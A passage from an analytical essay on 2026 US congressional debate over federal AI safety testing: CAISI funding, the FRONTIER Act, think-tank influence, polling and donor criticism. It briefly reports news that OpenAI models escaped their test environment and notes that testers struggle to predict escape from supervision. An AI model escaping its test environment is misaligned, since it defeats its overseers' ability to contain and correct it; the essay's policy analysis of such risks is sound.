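But sponsors can make their case without mentioning China or the race for AI leadership. None of the three sponsors mentions either in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office. Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself." Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican, says companies should "show they've done their homework" and welcomes that the bill leaves room for Utah's own safeguards. Press releases are also weak evidence of motive, because a sponsor who was persuaded by something else may still talk about competitiveness, knowing that opponents will raise it.

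Recent events probably matter at least as much as any of these arguments. Houchin's statement cited that week's news that OpenAI models had escaped their test environment. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire." Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April. The think tanks had been making much the same case since 2023, so their arguments alone can't explain why so many bills appeared in the second half of 2026.

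### Agreeing on capacity before rules

Members of Congress can also vote to hire testers without deciding what the government should do about a dangerous model. This may be why the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's CAISI bill unanimously, while bills that would bind developers have moved more slowly. Despite that agreement, Congress provided CAISI with no more than $10 million for 2026.

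Two think tanks on different sides of politics agree on funding for CAISI, but their agreement does not extend to mandatory vetting. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, called in March 2026 for CAISI to get at least $100 million a year. The center-left Third Way cited that figure in August and made the same request. Third Way also argues for mandatory vetting, without relying on the America First paper.

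Third Way's plan would require a review of every frontier model and bar the release of any that failed. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could run the reviews, with help from intelligence agencies. Mike Sexton, who wrote the memo, objects that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. Under the act, verifiers would report any imminent danger they found, but developers would not have to wait for a clean result before releasing a model.

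Sexton also says the goal is not to give the government "a standing veto" over releases. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that models that fail testing must stay off the market, although he would make such decisions temporary and reversible where possible. He compares the plan to the vetting of cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Medicines and nuclear plants need federal approval, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles and regulators test a sample later, which is the kind of system Sexton wants to replace.

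Support for CAISI's budget is weak evidence of support for licensing. A conservative who wants better information for the Pentagon and a liberal who wants a regulator can both vote for the same $100 million. They may not discover how much they disagree until CAISI finds something dangerous.

### What the polls asked

Public opinion gives politicians another reason to support safety rules, though not always federal testing. In a 2025 Gallup survey conducted in partnership with SCSP, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored keeping the rules.

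The question didn't name a specific rule, and it combined AI safety with data security. Someone who mainly wanted to protect medical records could have given the same answer as someone worried about bioweapons. The word "maintain" also suggests keeping existing rules, which may sound safer than creating new ones.

Gallup also asked who should test AI systems before release, and let respondents pick more than one answer. Independent experts were chosen by 72 percent, the government by 48 percent and the companies by 37 percent. These results fit the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers better than a central role for CAISI, though some respondents may think of government scientists as independent experts.

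Of the same respondents, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80 percent would accept slower development to keep safety rules, at least 59 percent must hold both views. Most people evidently want the United States to lead without insisting that it develop AI as fast as possible.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safeguards on advanced AI, asked about testing more directly. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online opt-in panels on June 10 and 11, 2026, the two days before the government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's models. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 65 percent preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22 percent preferred voluntary review. Support for required review was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50 percent.

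Three other questions asked whether voters supported a single proposal. Their answers show how much the label matters.

| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| A formal review before release | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Federal national-security testing | 59% | 56% | 65% |

The think tanks' preferred framing, national security, was the least popular of the three. Support for national-security testing was 16 points lower than support for mandatory safety testing among Democrats, and seven points lower among Republicans. The questions also differed in other ways, so the words "national security" may not fully explain the gap. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that this framing wins over voters.

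The framing may still appeal more to Republicans than to Democrats, though the nine-point gap between them could be chance. The survey had about 339 Republicans. If it had a similar number of Democrats, the margin of error on the gap would be

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 339 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 339) ≈ 7 points

for a simple random sample. The institute weighted its answers to match the population, which made its overall margin about 1.36 times larger than a simple random sample's. Applying the same factor here gives a margin of about ten points, slightly more than the gap itself.

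Both sponsors have a stake in the poll results. At SCSP, for example, Rasser has proposed a new testing agency. The AI Policy Institute has published its full questions, which makes its work easier to check, and it says most policy questions included the strongest objection to each option. But a poll can't show whether voters would accept a delayed product or a higher price, and people often support an unfamiliar safety measure when a survey describes it to them. The results show that a legislator who votes for testing probably won't anger many voters, but they don't show that many voters care enough to reward the vote.

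### Who rejected the case

The Trump administration was skeptical at first. Bullock writes that its officials spent months dismissing national-security concerns about AI while trying to override state safety laws. Lutnick's 2025 statement about "censorship and regulations" expressed a common suspicion that officials would use national security to regulate the industry.

Events in Congress have partly borne out the suspicion that a testing office might lead to binding rules. Alstott and some others always wanted such rules, but CNAS and IFP mostly asked for a better-funded testing office. By December 2026, three serious proposals would let the government block a model. But refusing to build a testing office would not have stopped the administration from using export controls against Anthropic, which showed that officials could restrict models without any testing law.

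Other critics accepted the goal but objected to the terms of the proposed legislation. In July, Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but concluded that its limits on state laws would make it harmful overall. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Barring states from regulating AI was also unpopular with voters. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 16 percent supported it, while 50 percent wanted states to act until Congress did.

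The July FRONTIER Act fits that middle position fairly well, since it would replace state rules with federal ones on the same subjects. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, found the bill unusually promising and noted that states would generally keep their authority over how people use AI. In November, Trahan dropped the limits on stronger state laws. The bill became more attractive to critics of those limits, but it no longer had Obernolte as its formal Republican co-leader. The available evidence doesn't show whether the change caused his absence, though it does suggest that cross-party support for testing may depend on a separate bargain over state laws.

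Some supporters of oversight reject government testing. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article, says Congress should license private verifiers instead of simply paying CAISI to run tests, "because the tests don't exist yet." That claim is too broad for cyber operations, where CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already run useful tests. The argument is stronger for loss of control, because testers still have few reliable ways to predict whether a model will escape supervision. But private verifiers would also have to invent those tests, and their customers would be the developers they inspect.

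### Who pays for the research?

Other critics have focused on the think tanks' donors. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has long considered advanced AI a potential catastrophe and has also given money to CNAS and IFP. Critics argued that a few wealthy donors were steering Washington toward speculative dangers and away from problems AI was already causing.

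Eric Schmidt has a more direct connection to SCSP, which he founded and chairs. Anthropic listed both Schmidt and Moskovitz as investors when it announced its first major funding round in 2021. A donor with shares in a developer could benefit from rules that smaller competitors find hard to meet. But federal testing can also hurt a developer by exposing its product's faults, so a donor's policy preference can't be inferred from these investments.

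The think tanks say donors don't control their conclusions. CNAS states in its reports that it has sole editorial control over its research, and RAND states that its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its sponsors. RAND's published results are better evidence than these statements, which describe a policy but don't prove that everybody follows it. In a 2024 experiment, RAND found that language models gave no significant help in planning a biological attack, a result that a donor trying to buy alarming findings would not want.

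Funding may have had more influence on which questions researchers chose. A foundation that worries about pandemics will pay for studies of pandemics, and think tanks that need grants will hire people to do them. Officials then hear more about biological weapons than about other problems, such as unfair decisions by hiring software. This is a fair criticism of the think tanks' priorities, but readers have to examine the studies themselves to judge whether a particular model can help somebody make a virus.

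### Did the think tanks persuade Congress?

The bills show that politicians adopted much of the case. They provide much less evidence that the think tanks caused them to do so.

The clearest evidence of the think tanks' influence is President Biden's 2023 executive order. Alstott suggested a threshold of 10^26 training operations to the Senate on September 19 of that year. Six weeks later, Biden's order required reports from developers of models above the same threshold, and Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft the order. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and the FRONTIER Act later used the same number, but congressional staff could have taken it from the order without reading Alstott's testimony.

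Sponsors of the 2026 bills have pointed to several other influences. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how AI systems develop their successors, much as IFP recommended in August. Its sponsors say it responds to a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) describes four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers, and welcomes the largest companies' calls for regulation.

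The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers have other advocates. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, who argues for "a competitive market of independent verifiers," praised the bill in a statement included in Capitol Releases. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil-society advocates with improving it but did not name any group.

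The think tanks probably made it easier for Congress to act quickly, because a legislator who became alarmed in April or July could find a budget for CAISI and several designs for a testing law already written. That is less influence than persuading legislators to care about the danger. To show that the think tanks had more influence, a researcher would need early drafts of the bills, records of meetings, or accounts from the staff who wrote the bills.
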